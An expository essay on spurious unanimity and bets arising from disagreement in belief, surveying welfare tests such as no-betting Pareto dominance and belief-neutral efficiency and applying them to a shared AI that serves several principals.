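The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin gave the objection its usual name, *spurious unanimity*, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015). He calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In the cases that matter here, they agree because their differences in belief offset their differences in taste.

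### A duel, a war and a bridge

In their 2004 paper on Harsanyi's theorem, Gilboa and colleagues imagine two men who have agreed to fight a duel. Either can back out. To each, winning is worth 1, calling the duel off is worth 0, and losing is worth −5, because the loser dies. So each will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Both put their own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. But only one can win, so their true chances can't add up to more than 100%. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would expect a payoff of −2 from fighting, and both would back out.

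The gentlemen want opposite outcomes and have contradictory beliefs about which will happen. They agree to the duel because each expects the outcome he wants. Gilboa and his coauthors claim only that society should not use this agreement to justify the duel, not that somebody should stop it. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, describes a similar case on a larger scale, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

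Spurious unanimity can also arise in choices that nobody would call bets. In Mongin's main example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that has modernised fast. One group in the poor country is tired of the old way of life and expects the bridge to end it, while the other treasures it and expects the bridge to add a little convenience and change nothing important. Both groups want the bridge, but whatever it does to the country, one of them will get something it did not want.

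Mongin argues that the organisation should give this agreement no weight. An outsider who approves of the bridge ought to have a reason, and the fact that people prefer it is not itself a reason. The outsider also shouldn't use their own reasons, because the point of following people's preferences is to leave the judgement to them. The outsider can adopt the people's reasons if those agree. But if they conflict, the outsider has to decide which group is right, and the principle of following unanimous preferences doesn't help with that, so the outsider can't reach a verdict. Mongin doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea or assume that anybody is irrational.

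Such cases are easy to construct, even from a small disagreement. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both expect a dry day. They also both know that a certain spinner has a one-in-three chance of landing on blue. Consider the event that it rains, the spinner lands on blue, or both. Alice gives this event a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3, or about 53%, and Bob gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3, or about 47%. So Alice thinks the event is more likely than not, and Bob thinks it is less likely than not. If one of them will get a cake, both will prefer that Alice gets it if the event happens and Bob gets it if it doesn't, rather than the reverse. (They may still prefer half a cake each to either plan.) Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, people who differ at all in their probabilities, and who rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways,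 will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many choices. A shared AI that can use random numbers can use them in place of the spinner.

### Permission and evidence

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014), the finance professor Darrell Duffie sees little philosophical justification for the state to stop two investors from trading when they know they are doing so only because their beliefs differ, and the trade harms nobody else. The trade makes both of their fortunes less steady, and no single set of probabilities gives both of them an expected profit, but they know this and want to go ahead anyway. Duffie was responding to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who had proposed a government agency that would approve new financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling.

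Duffie also worries that a rule against trades based purely on disagreement would keep people with unpopular opinions out of the market. If an investor thinks a market is in a bubble and most other investors don't, they can trade only because they disagree, and often no statistical test could show beforehand who is right. He is more open to intervening where a trade might bring down a major financial firm, or where a gambler has an addiction with a demonstrable neurological cause.

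Duffie and Mongin are partly talking about different things. A person's consent to a deal can be *evidence* that the deal is good for them. It can also be *permission*, which makes it wrong for others to interfere even if the deal is bad for them. Mongin observes that someone may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for them on the whole. That preference is a reason for others to leave the smoker alone, but it does not show that smoking is good for them. Likewise, Ann and Bill's agreement to bet on the price of oil may well give them the right to bet without being any evidence that both will gain.

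A ban by Duffie's state would prevent people from betting, but if a shared AI merely leaves a bet out of its policy, Alice and Bob can still make it with their own money. An argument against bans therefore doesn't show that the AI has to help. But the AI works for Alice and Bob, and an agent that won't do something all of its principals want owes them a better explanation than a stranger would. A stockbroker who thinks a client's trade is foolish may say so, but will normally still place the order.

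However, Pareto optimality requires the AI to do much more than place the bets its principals request. It must also search their opinions for disagreements and arrange a bet wherever both sides would expect to profit, even on matters none of them had thought of betting on. Permission can explain why the AI may carry out a bet that Alice and Bob have asked for. But to show that it should look for more bets, we would have to treat the gains as real benefits to both of them, and Mongin's argument puts that in doubt.

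### Whether a belief is a kind of taste

Duffie replies that a person's utilities and probabilities are both "reflections of personal taste". If two people may trade because one likes apples and the other likes bananas, he asks, on what grounds could anyone forbid them from trading because they assign different odds?

He supports this with some mathematics, which the oil bet can illustrate. Ann thinks expensive oil is twice as likely as cheap oil, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. If $x_1$ is the money she will have if oil is expensive and $x_2$ the money she will have if it is cheap, she values her position at the left-hand side of this equation:

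$$\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{3}x_1\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}x_2\right)$$

The right-hand side fits a different story, in which Ann thinks the two prices are equally likely but values a dollar twice as much when oil is expensive, perhaps because she drives a long way to work. Since the two sides are equal, Ann makes the same choices in both stories, and nobody could tell from those choices which story is true. A similar story fits Bill if he needs money more when oil is cheap, perhaps because he works for an oil company. The trade would then be insurance, and both would gain from it given their shared belief that the two prices are equally likely.

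Duffie points out that this can always be done, as long as the two people agree about which events are impossible. If a regulator accused a trader of betting, the trader could reply that she was protecting herself against a risk built into her own preferences, and Duffie doesn't see how anyone could check. He adds that a difference in beliefs corresponds to a very special mathematical form of utility. If someone's utility departs slightly from that form, a difference in beliefs alone no longer explains their choices, and it would be odd for the law to change its verdict at that point.

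These are good arguments against a regulator who sees only trades, because choices may not reveal whether a person has an unusual belief or an unusual need. But they don't show that beliefs and needs are the same. Somebody who wears a heavy coat on a mild morning may expect snow or may just like the coat. We can't tell which by looking, but we can ask, and only the person who expects snow can turn out to be mistaken. *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) raises its own doubts about restricting such trades, but assumes for the sake of argument that beliefs and tastes are separable.

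People ask experts about probabilities but not about their own tastes. They also criticise wishful thinking, or letting wants influence beliefs, as Aumann noted in a 1987 passage that Gilboa and colleagues quote. That criticism would make no sense if beliefs were just another kind of want. Beliefs are also supposed to change with information, while tastes usually don't. A very good forecast that oil will probably be cheap would therefore affect Ann differently depending on why she wants the deal. If she trusts the forecast, she will lose interest in a bet, but she will still want to insure her drive to work against expensive oil, at a price that fits the new odds.

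The AI that Critch and Russell describe multiplies each principal's probabilities by that principal's utilities, so by Duffie's equivalence it arrives at the same policy whichever of the two stories about Ann is true. It doesn't need to know whether it is settling a bet or paying out insurance, but an AI that is meant to avoid bets does. If that AI learns about its principals only by watching what they choose, it may refuse Ann the insurance she needs or help her gamble. It would have to ask them, and they may have reasons not to answer honestly.

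### Whether somebody has to be wrong

When one person is certain that oil will be expensive and another is certain that it won't, one of them is wrong. It is less clear that either is wrong when they only assign different probabilities. If the price goes to $120, Bill can reply that he gave this a one in three chance. There may not even be a correct probability that he should have given instead.

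The case against the bet still holds, because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct probability. No single estimate of the probability makes the oil bet attractive to both sides, so anyone who applies the same estimate to both will find that at least one person has nothing to gain.

Duffie would answer that we should judge Ann's side of the deal by Ann's beliefs and Bill's side by Bill's. That is certainly how to predict whether they will sign, but it seems less suitable for judging how they will fare, since both will face the same price of oil.

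Mongin and Gilboa's group both consider only people who reason impeccably, so that nobody can blame the problem on bad reasoning. Gilboa and his coauthors ask whether Ann and Bill should trust their own estimates a little less, knowing that others disagree, and answer that perhaps they should. Real people may be much worse at judging how far to trust themselves. Duffie mentions a finding that 94% of university professors believe they are better at their jobs than their average colleague. People who overrate themselves will gladly agree to a policy that favours whoever turns out to be more competent, because each expects to benefit.

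Mongin takes the argument too far when he holds that unanimity can be spurious even if everybody knows all the facts. In a second version of the bridge story, the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the old ways gone and would rather the poor stayed poor, because comfortable people make political demands. The other wants the poor to be comfortable and would rather keep the old ways. Each group cares more about the effect it wants than the one it doesn't, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement still carries no weight, since their reasons are opposed.

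But the fruit swap has the same structure. Alice wants Bob's apple but would rather keep her banana, Bob wants the banana but would rather keep his apple, and they agree to trade. If opposed reasons were enough to discredit an agreement, they would discredit almost every ordinary trade. The groups in the second bridge story may be unattractive in other ways, but neither is mistaken about what it will get. The problem with a bet is that the parties' reasons can't all be true, and without the contradiction they would have no deal. Gilboa and his coauthors base their case on this narrower problem, arguing that a unanimous conclusion loses much of its appeal if accepting it means conceding that somebody reached it through a mistake.

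Even people who hold the same belief can mislead an outsider by agreeing. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball in private, look at it and put it back. Someone then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. A person who drew white will say no, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white, which has a 10% chance. If both people say no, anyone who hears their answers can work out that both drew white. The total is therefore two, so the event that both called unlikely has certainly happened.

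The same difficulty affects a well-known attempt to save the unanimity principle. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that society should follow unanimous preferences only on choices where everyone agrees about the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this rule can still commit society to a choice that everybody would reject if they pooled their private information. It adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the rule would already know enough to pool the information for them. A shared AI that has collected its principals' beliefs is in the same position, and it may be the only party able to see that they would stop agreeing if they shared what they know.

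### What the bets buy

Critch's argument for using every mutual gain is about getting people to cooperate, so it doesn't depend on whether the gains are real. A mediator may not know anyone's fallback, as he told Filan, and each gain left out of the plan makes it more likely that somebody walks away.

Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's and Bob's fallbacks are each equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 30, independently of each other. An even split of the cake, worth 20, beats each person's fallback half of the time, so both will accept it only 25% of the time. The wager, worth 27 to each by their own beliefs, beats each person's fallback 85% of the time, so the chance that they both accept and share a robot nearly triples, to about 72%.

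Once the cake arrives, the loser gets nothing, which is worse than every fallback in that range. The wager can also bring together people who would do better apart. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying their own robot, both would still accept a wager that they each value at 27. But the wager yields 30 in total, whatever colour the cake is, while two separate robots would yield 44. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the wager's expected value is 15 or less for at least one of them. Critch acknowledged this problem in the recording example. He joined the interview because he was willing to bet on a false belief. Had he known the truth, he might have stayed away, and he said that this might have been the ethically right result.

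He nevertheless worries about what people do when they fail to cooperate. He mentioned companies fighting over technical standards, and countries fighting over AI as companies might fight over oil. The argument for bets is strongest here, because the fallback can itself be a bad bet. Imagine two governments that could share an AI worth 20 to each, or else race to build their own. The winner of the race gets 24 and the loser gets nothing. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each values the race at 21.6 and turns down the even split. Suppose they also disagree, as sharply as Alice and Bob do about the cake, about some fact that the shared AI will observe. A wager on that fact would be worth 27 to each, so both would prefer it to racing. It would pay out 30 in total, against 24 for the race, and would spare the rest of the world an arms race.

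In this case a bet inside the shared AI replaces a more wasteful bet outside it, and an AI that refused to bet might do harm. But the justification now depends on the damage the race would do, rather than on the idea that both governments benefit because both agreed. It also fails if there is a better way to bring them together. If each government lowered its estimate of its chance of winning the race from 90% to 80%, the race would be worth only 19.2 to it, and both would take the even split without a wager. An honest conversation about who would win could therefore prevent the race as the bet does, without leaving either government with nothing.

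The cooperation argument also assumes that people will sign whichever plan scores highest by their own beliefs and utilities. The referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues who expected people to prefer fairer plans was not persuaded of this by the reply. In the cake example, each person values the wager at 7 more than the even split. If each dislikes a lopsided result enough to outweigh that 7, they will choose to cut the cake in half, and an AI that insists on the wager will make agreement less likely.

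The referee offered no evidence for this, and a defender of the rule can say that a dislike of unfairness belongs in the utilities like any other preference. If it is included, the wager is no longer a Pareto improvement and the AI won't propose it. That is a fair reply, but it requires whoever writes down the utilities to include such preferences. If they count only cake, they will find mutual gains that the people involved don't want. Critch suggested to Filan that fairness be a separate constraint, though he did not say what form it should take.

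### Bets that nobody noticed

Duffie's two investors, Ann and Bill, know that they are trading only because they disagree. Duffie makes this a condition of the example, and his defence of trades between consenting adults depends on it. People who sign an AI's policy without seeing the bets inside it don't meet this condition, so they haven't given even the sort of permission that Ann and Bill give each other.

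Filan suggested that people already live with institutions in which those who know more do better, such as the stock market and dating, and that these seem stable. Critch did not accept that people are broadly happy with the stock market, and he distrusted claims of that kind in general. He described a room of thirty people in which someone says that everybody is obviously fine with meeting at six in the morning. Nobody speaks up, so the meetings are held at six, even though many of those present would have objected if they had known that others would too. Principals could sign a shared policy in the same way, each taking the others' enthusiasm as a sign that someone has checked the details.

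Demanding that everybody understand everything would be unreasonable. People sign leases and insurance contracts they have only skimmed. Filan noted that making every trade fully transparent could take an enormous amount of communication. Critch agreed that it would create a lot of work, but he could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, much as they now have a right to education.

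A less demanding standard would be to tell people only the general rule. Nobody can talk through a thousand possible sequences of observations, but two sentences are enough to explain that the AI will increasingly favour whoever predicts its observations best, and that the others may end up with very little. People who sign after hearing this have agreed to a series of bets without knowing each one, just as poker players agree to play before the hands are dealt.

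A general warning that people with wrong expectations tend to lose would be better than silence, but it would not have helped Critch in the recording example, because it would hardly have made him think about his neighbour's conversations. He needed to hear about that particular loss. A better check would be to tell each principal, in plain words, in which situations they stand to lose most, who would gain, and what that person believes. If the principal still wants the policy, it is hard to say that they didn't consent. A principal who backs out shows that their earlier signature gave the bet little support. Overconfident people may pass this check too easily, because they will think the bad situations too unlikely to matter. Their consent is still genuine permission, but it is poor evidence that the policy will be good for them.

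Many signers also commit other people to the deal. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending a person's right to act on their own beliefs, however odd, but not extending that defence to institutions that manage other people's money. They would be troubled by a pension fund that offered its members half the market's return and justified this by saying it had adopted a more optimistic belief on their behalf. A minister who commits a country to a shared AI, or a director who commits a company, is in a similar position to the fund's manager. The policy is based on the signer's beliefs, and if those are wrong, most of the loss falls on people who may never have held them.

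## Tests of a deal that do not decide whose belief is right

The members of a pension fund, or the citizens of a country whose minister has signed up to a shared AI, need a way to judge the deal that doesn't rest on the signer's beliefs. Anyone who could reliably find out whose beliefs are right could use those to judge the deal, but could also tell the parties, who would then have nothing to bet on. In the early 2010s, economists began to propose tests that don't require knowing whose beliefs are right. Someone who applies such a test supposes that the parties agreed about the facts, without specifying what the facts are, and works out whether the deal would still make sense.

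### One belief that would justify the deal for everyone

Gilboa and colleagues call their test *no-betting Pareto dominance*. It compares a deal *f* with the arrangement *g* that the deal would replace. The deal passes if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the deal affects prefers *f* to *g*, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one belief such that, if everyone affected held it, they would all still prefer *f* to *g*.

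Let $u_i$ be person *i*'s utility and $p_0(s)$ the probability that the shared belief gives to situation *s*. The shared-belief condition requires some $p_0$ for which

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(f(s)) \;>\; \sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(g(s)) \quad \text{for every affected person } i.$$

Nobody has to hold this belief or even find it likely. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, explain the idea with a mother whose two children want to trade on what the stock market will do. She may not know which child is mistaken, but she can ask them for one consistent story in which both benefit from the trade. If they can't produce one, she knows at least one of them is making a mistake.

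Agnes and Barry would both expect to gain from their start-up if they shared the belief that its chance of success was 50%. No shared belief about oil would make both Ann and Bill expect to gain, and none about the cake would do so for Alice and Bob. If *p* is the shared chance that the cake is red, Alice prefers the wager to half a cake only if 30*p* is more than 20, so *p* must be above 2/3, while Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − *p*) is more than 20, so *p* must be below 1/3.

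To check the shared-belief condition, an AI needs to know what its principals want but not what they believe, so they can't sway that part of the test by misstating their beliefs. Gayer and colleagues show that this check is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Knowing what people want is hard because, as Duffie points out, an unusual need can look exactly like an unusual belief. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who avoids this problem by prescribing the utilities, but the owners of a household robot have no such regulator. The regulator might, for instance, require a pension fund to be more averse to risk than a hedge fund.

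The shared-belief condition has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a justifying belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected people's utilities, the deal raises the weighted sum in at least one situation. The proof imagines a game in which one player picks a situation, the other picks an affected person, and the first player wins the amount the deal adds to that person's utility in that situation. A justifying belief is a way of picking situations at random that wins on average whichever person the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, the first player has such a strategy exactly when they could beat any random choice of person that the opponent announced in advance. They can beat an announced choice exactly when, with its probabilities as the weights, the deal raises the weighted sum in at least one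 situation.

So one set of weights is enough to show that a deal fails. With equal weights, the cake wager scores 15 and the even split scores 20, whatever the colour.

Gilboa and colleagues also prove that no bet, as they define it, can pass. Suppose a single belief did justify a bet for everyone. Each person starts from a riskless position and doesn't like risk, so each would have to expect more money from the bet than they had before. The group's expected total would therefore have to rise. But a bet never increases the group's total in any situation, so this is impossible. The argument fails if people like risk, which matters for one version of the cake below.

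### What a bookmaker could learn

A deal that people accept but that fails the test also reveals something about their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob preferred the wager to getting half a cake each. A stranger who knows their utilities can infer that Alice puts the chance of red above 2/3 and that Bob puts it below 1/3. The stranger offers Alice a bet that pays her a dollar if the cake is red and costs her a dollar if it is green, offers Bob the opposite bet, and charges each of them 20 cents. Before the fee, each expects to gain at least 33 cents, so both will accept if they don't much mind risking a dollar. The dollar payments cancel out, and the stranger keeps 40 cents whatever the colour.

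Gilboa and colleagues show that this works in general when the only good is money and nobody likes risk. If people accept a deal that fails the shared-belief condition, a bookmaker can design side bets that add up to zero in every situation and that at least two of those people would take, in some amount, from any riskless starting point. The bookmaker can do this without knowing anyone's beliefs, just from the fact that they accepted the deal, though how much they will stake may depend on their beliefs. If the deal passes, they might all hold the same belief, so the bookmaker can't be sure of finding takers.

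This is a good reason to be suspicious of such deals, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, and a bookmaker who knew their beliefs could profit from them too, though their deal doesn't reveal the disagreement. The principals of a shared AI also face a practical risk, because an outsider who knows what they want and sees which policy they signed may learn how to win money from them.

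### The ruined pillow

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a story from a textbook by the economist David Kreps. Two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, argue about what is inside a pillow. Stiglitz is 90% sure the filling is natural down, and Wilson is 90% sure it is artificial. They bet $100. The only way to find out is to cut the pillow open, which ruins it, so they agree that the winner will buy a new one for $50.

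Each man thinks he has a 90% chance of gaining $50 and a 10% chance of losing $100, so each expects to gain $35. Together they are certain to lose $50. No shared belief could justify the bet, because it would have to put the chance of natural down both above 2/3 and below 1/3, the same impossible requirement as for the cake.

The bet therefore fails the no-betting test. But not betting doesn't count as an improvement on betting under that test either, because both men would rather bet. The test leaves the two options unranked, which seems too weak a result when a good pillow is at stake.

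Brunnermeier and colleagues reach a firmer verdict by ignoring what each man expects under his own belief. Their planner knows that somebody's belief is distorted but not whose, so the planner considers every *mixture*, or weighted average, of the parties' beliefs. For the pillow, these range from a 10% to a 90% chance of natural down. The planner applies each of these beliefs to both men. A verdict is *belief-neutral* if it is the same under all of them.

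In one version of the test, the planner adds up people's utilities using fixed weights. Policy *x* is belief-neutral superior to policy *y* if *x*'s weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high as *y*'s under every mixture, and higher under at least one. If the weights are equal and neither man minds risk, leaving the pillow alone is superior to the bet by $50 under every mixture.

The other version requires no weights. A policy is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every mixture, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, though the alternative may differ between mixtures. A policy is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any mixture. Under Stiglitz's belief, the bet is worth $35 to him and −$85 to Wilson. If Wilson instead gave Stiglitz $80, the average amount the bet would transfer between them, both would be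 better off because they would save the pillow. Under Wilson's belief, Stiglitz would pay Wilson $80. Under every mixture, some payment of this kind leaves both better off than the bet does, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

Brunnermeier and colleagues compare the bet to pollution. Economists call a harm that one person's choice imposes on others an externality, and even people who dislike regulation usually accept limits on externalities. Stiglitz believes that he gains $35 by doing $85 of damage to Wilson, and Wilson believes the reverse, so neither thinks he is the victim. According to a footnote, one of the three authors disagrees with calling this an externality. That author has a point, because victims of pollution, unlike the two bettors, usually haven't agreed to the activity that harms them.

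The planner must also be sure that the men are betting because each expects to win. If they enjoy betting, the enjoyment may be worth more to them than the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking them.

### Good faith

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test that still respects what people want. Ann asks her father about a bet she is about to make with Bill, who is not related to her in this example. Her father says he trusts her judgement, but if she is right, Bill is making a mistake and she is taking advantage of it. By her own belief, she ought to tell Bill not to bet.

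A deal passes this *unanimity* test if everyone affected has an expected gain under their own beliefs and under the beliefs of each of the others. This is the same as requiring everyone to gain under every mixture of these beliefs, because a person's expected gain under a mixture is a weighted average of their expected gains under the individual beliefs.

Agnes and Barry pass, since both would gain on average whether the chance of success were 90%, as she believes, or 30%, as he does. Ada, another founder in the same paper, does not. Her investor, Babbage, puts in $1 million for half the profit, and Ada must work sixteen hours a day for three years. She thinks the company has a 90% chance of being worth $10 million, and he thinks the chance is 30%. Suppose that those three years are worth $3 million to her and that neither of them minds risk. If the company succeeds, her half of the profit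 will be $4.5 million, so her share is worth about $4 million on average by her belief but only $1.35 million by his. Babbage gains on average by either belief. Their deal passes the no-betting test because both would gain at 90%, even though Babbage is profiting from a decision that, by his own belief, is bad for Ada.

It is less clear whether that is wrong than it is with a bet. Ada may know her idea better than Babbage does, and a rule barring investors from backing anyone more optimistic than themselves would stop many useful companies from starting. The unanimity test is better for identifying where somebody ought to speak up than for deciding which deals to forbid.

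### The cake at three values

So far, half a cake has been worth 20 to Alice and Bob. If we change that number but keep a whole cake at 30 and the beliefs at 90% and 10%, we can see that the tests measure different things.

| Half a cake is worth | Total utility, even split and wager | Shared chance of red needed to justify the wager | No-betting test | Unanimity test | Belief-neutral sum, equal weights | Belief-neutral Pareto version |
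|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 and 30 | above 2/3 and below 1/3 | fails | fails | wager inferior | wager inefficient |
| 15 | 30 and 30 | above 1/2 and below 1/2 | fails | fails | a tie | both efficient |
| 10 | 20 and 30 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | passes | fails | wager superior | even split inefficient |

At 20, the wager fails every test. It lowers total utility from 40 to 30 under every belief. The wager remains inferior with unequal weights, as long as the weight on Alice is between about 29% and 71%. Outside that range, the verdict depends on which mixture the planner uses.

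If half the cake is worth 20 to each person, the wager is inefficient under the Pareto version only if the robot can use lotteries, as Critch and Russell assume it can. Under a shared 90% chance of red, the wager is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. An even split would be worse for Alice. But the robot could give her the whole cake with an 80% chance and otherwise cut it in half, whatever its colour, which would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him. Without lotteries, no alternative would be better for one of them and at least as good for the other under that shared belief, and the wager would be neither efficient nor inefficient.

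At 15, the wager is zero-sum. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, so no shared belief lets both of them gain, and the wager fails the no-betting test. But it isn't belief-neutral inefficient, because every way of handing out the cake gives a total of 30. The belief-neutral tests detect waste, so they don't rule out a bet that wastes nothing. Many real bets are wasteful because people who dislike risk lose something by taking on more of it. But someone who objects to the wager mainly because it leaves one principal with nothing will need a different test.

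Suppose Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 10 and a whole one at 30, perhaps because each is giving a party and needs a whole cake. If they agreed that red and green were equally likely, the wager would be like a fair coin toss, and each would value it at 15. That is better than 10, so the wager passes the no-betting test. This doesn't contradict the proof that no bet can pass, because that proof assumes that nobody likes risk, and people who value half a cake at only a third of a whole one would rather gamble than split the cake.

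The no-betting test is still too generous in passing the wager when the existing plan is worth 10 to each person. A real coin toss would also be worth 15 to each of them. They value the wager at 27, and the extra 12 comes entirely from their disagreement. The wager fails the test when compared with a coin toss, because for both people to gain, the shared chance of red would have to be both above and below one half. A deal can therefore pass because it includes something useful along with a bet. The unanimity test rejects the wager, which is worth only 3 to Alice by Bob's belief, but accepts the coin toss, which passes by anybody's belief. A designer who used the no-betting test would have to compare a proposed policy with the best plan that ignores the disputed fact, as well as with the plan it replaces.

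### Justifying beliefs that nobody holds

Under the no-betting test, any belief can justify a deal, however far it is from what the parties think. Gilboa and colleagues defend this with an example in which two people, Amy and Bruce, face three possible situations.

| Situation | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Utilities with the deal (Amy, Bruce) | Utilities without it (Amy, Bruce) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
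| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

Amy gains from the deal if situation 1 is likelier than situation 3, and Bruce gains if situation 2 is likelier than situation 1. Each believes their own condition holds, so both want the deal. A shared belief that justifies the deal must rank situation 2 as the most likely and situation 3 as the least likely, for example by giving situations 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. But both Amy and Bruce consider situation 3 at least as likely as situation 2, so no mixture of their beliefs justifies the deal.

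Gilboa and colleagues argue that if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and all of them might be. The justifying belief is not far-fetched, since none of its probabilities differs from Amy's by more than 0.075. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that they are looking for losses caused by disagreement, not mistakes that everyone shares, and that a planner with other evidence can use a larger or smaller set of beliefs.

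The choice of test can reverse the verdict. With equal weights, the deal adds 1 to total utility in situation 2 and subtracts 1 in situation 3. The expected gain and loss cancel out under Amy's belief, and the loss is larger under every other mixture of the beliefs. Keeping things as they are is therefore belief-neutral superior, even though the deal is an improvement by the no-betting test.

Abigail and Bart's investment is an argument for narrowing the set of beliefs that the no-betting test allows. The investment passes the test because both would gain if they thought the third situation, which pays them four units each, was reasonably likely. But both rule that situation out, since each is certain of a different one of the other two. Gilboa and colleagues respond that an observer who sees two people staking everything on contradictory certainties has reason to doubt what they agree on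 too.

That is a fair reason to doubt them, but the same paper points out that it creates a loophole. For any bet, someone could add to the model a situation in which the deal brings everybody eternal bliss. Even if everyone gives that situation a probability of zero, a belief that gives it a high probability would justify the bet. This matters for a powerful AI because somebody can always describe something wonderful that the AI might do. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the test works only if people choose carefully which situations to include.

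Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes fixing this by requiring the justifying belief to keep every probability on which all the parties already agree. Qu argues that outsiders question people's beliefs because those beliefs conflict, so this reason doesn't apply where the parties agree.

Qu's example is another pillow, which costs $90. Alice and Bob agree that there is a 10% chance it contains goose down. If it does, they split the cost and resell it for $150, making $30 each. If it contains ordinary feathers, Alice pays Bob $10 and also pays for the pillow. If it contains polyester, Bob pays Alice $10 and pays for the pillow. Alice thinks the chance of feathers is 10% and of polyester 80%, and Bob thinks the reverse, so each expects to gain $1. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would also expect to gain if they shared the belief that the chances were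 70% for goose down, 20% for feathers and 10% for polyester. But if the chance of goose down stays at the 10% they agree on, they lose $75 between them on average, so no shared belief with that chance can make both of them expect to gain.

Abigail and Bart also fail Qu's test, because they agree that situation 3 is impossible. Amy and Bruce pass it. They agree that situation 3 is at least as likely as situation 2, but they don't agree on the probability of anything that is in doubt. This makes the repair fragile, since if one principal gives eternal bliss a chance of one in a million and another gives it two in a million, the loophole may open again. The test also requires knowing the parties' beliefs, which the shared-belief condition did not.

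### Approving a bet in stages

Principals may revise an AI's policy many times, and checking each revision separately may not be enough. Gayer and colleagues give an example in which two changes each pass the no-betting test but add up to a pure bet. Suppose Alice is certain of red and Bob is certain of green, with their utilities measured relative to what the original policy gives them.

| Policy | If red (Alice, Bob) | If green (Alice, Bob) |
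|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After one change | 2, −3 | −1, 2 |
| After another change | 4, −4 | −4, 4 |

Both people want each change, and each change would benefit them both under some shared chance of red. For the move from the original policy to the middle one, that chance is between 1/3 and 2/5. For the move from the middle policy to the last, it is between 3/5 and 2/3, so no single chance justifies both moves. Going straight from the original policy to the last would require a chance both above and below 1/2, which is impossible.

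If people start without risk and every change keeps the total in each situation the same, they can't reach a bet this way, because the first change would have to be a bet. But in the example, the first change lowers the total by 1 if the cake is red and raises it by 1 if it is green. An AI that makes things and does work for people changes totals all the time. Gayer and colleagues also show that if one person's outcomes can vary freely without affecting anyone else's, a series of approved changes can produce any mutual gain, including a pure bet. This works by changing one person's outcomes at a time, justifying each change by that person's own belief, and giving everyone else a tiny bonus so that they agree.

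The unanimity test doesn't have this problem. If each change makes everyone better off according to every person's beliefs, so do all the changes together. Users of the no-betting test can protect themselves by comparing each new policy with the original instead of the latest version, as long as they agree on which policy was the original.

### Where the tests give no answer

The starting point also matters because different arrangements can leave no room for a further no-betting improvement. Gilboa and colleagues find a whole range of them when two people divide a fixed amount of money and dislike risk. The range runs from nobody bearing any risk to the two having made every bet they both want, and the test gives no reason to move in either direction. If half a cake is worth 20, a robot that starts with the even split may keep it, and so may a robot that starts with the wager. Two principals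 who are still negotiating their first policy therefore can't use the test to choose between the split and the wager.

The belief-neutral tests can also fail to rank two options. In another version of the pillow story, Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow contains something poisonous. If it does, nobody needs to replace it, and getting rid of it is worth $100, which Brunnermeier and colleagues assume goes to him. The bet then adds $100 to the total if the pillow is poisonous and costs $50 if it isn't. On average, it loses $35 by Stiglitz's belief and gains $85 by Wilson's, so neither option is superior. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise choosing an efficient option if there is one, avoiding an inefficient one, and otherwise leaving the market alone. A shared AI can't follow the last part so easily, because it has no market to leave alone and carrying out its present policy is also a choice.

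The criterion in Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, yields a ranking more often because it is pessimistic. As Gilboa and colleagues describe it, the planner judges each option by the person who would do worst, under the worst belief that the planner or that person considers possible. If those beliefs run from 10% to 90%, the cake wager scores 3, which is what Alice can expect under Bob's belief. It loses to the even split at all three values of half a cake. When half a cake is worth 10, a coin toss scores 15 and beats both the wager and the split. Because the criterion is so cautious, one person's slight loss under a far-fetched belief can outweigh large gains for everyone else.

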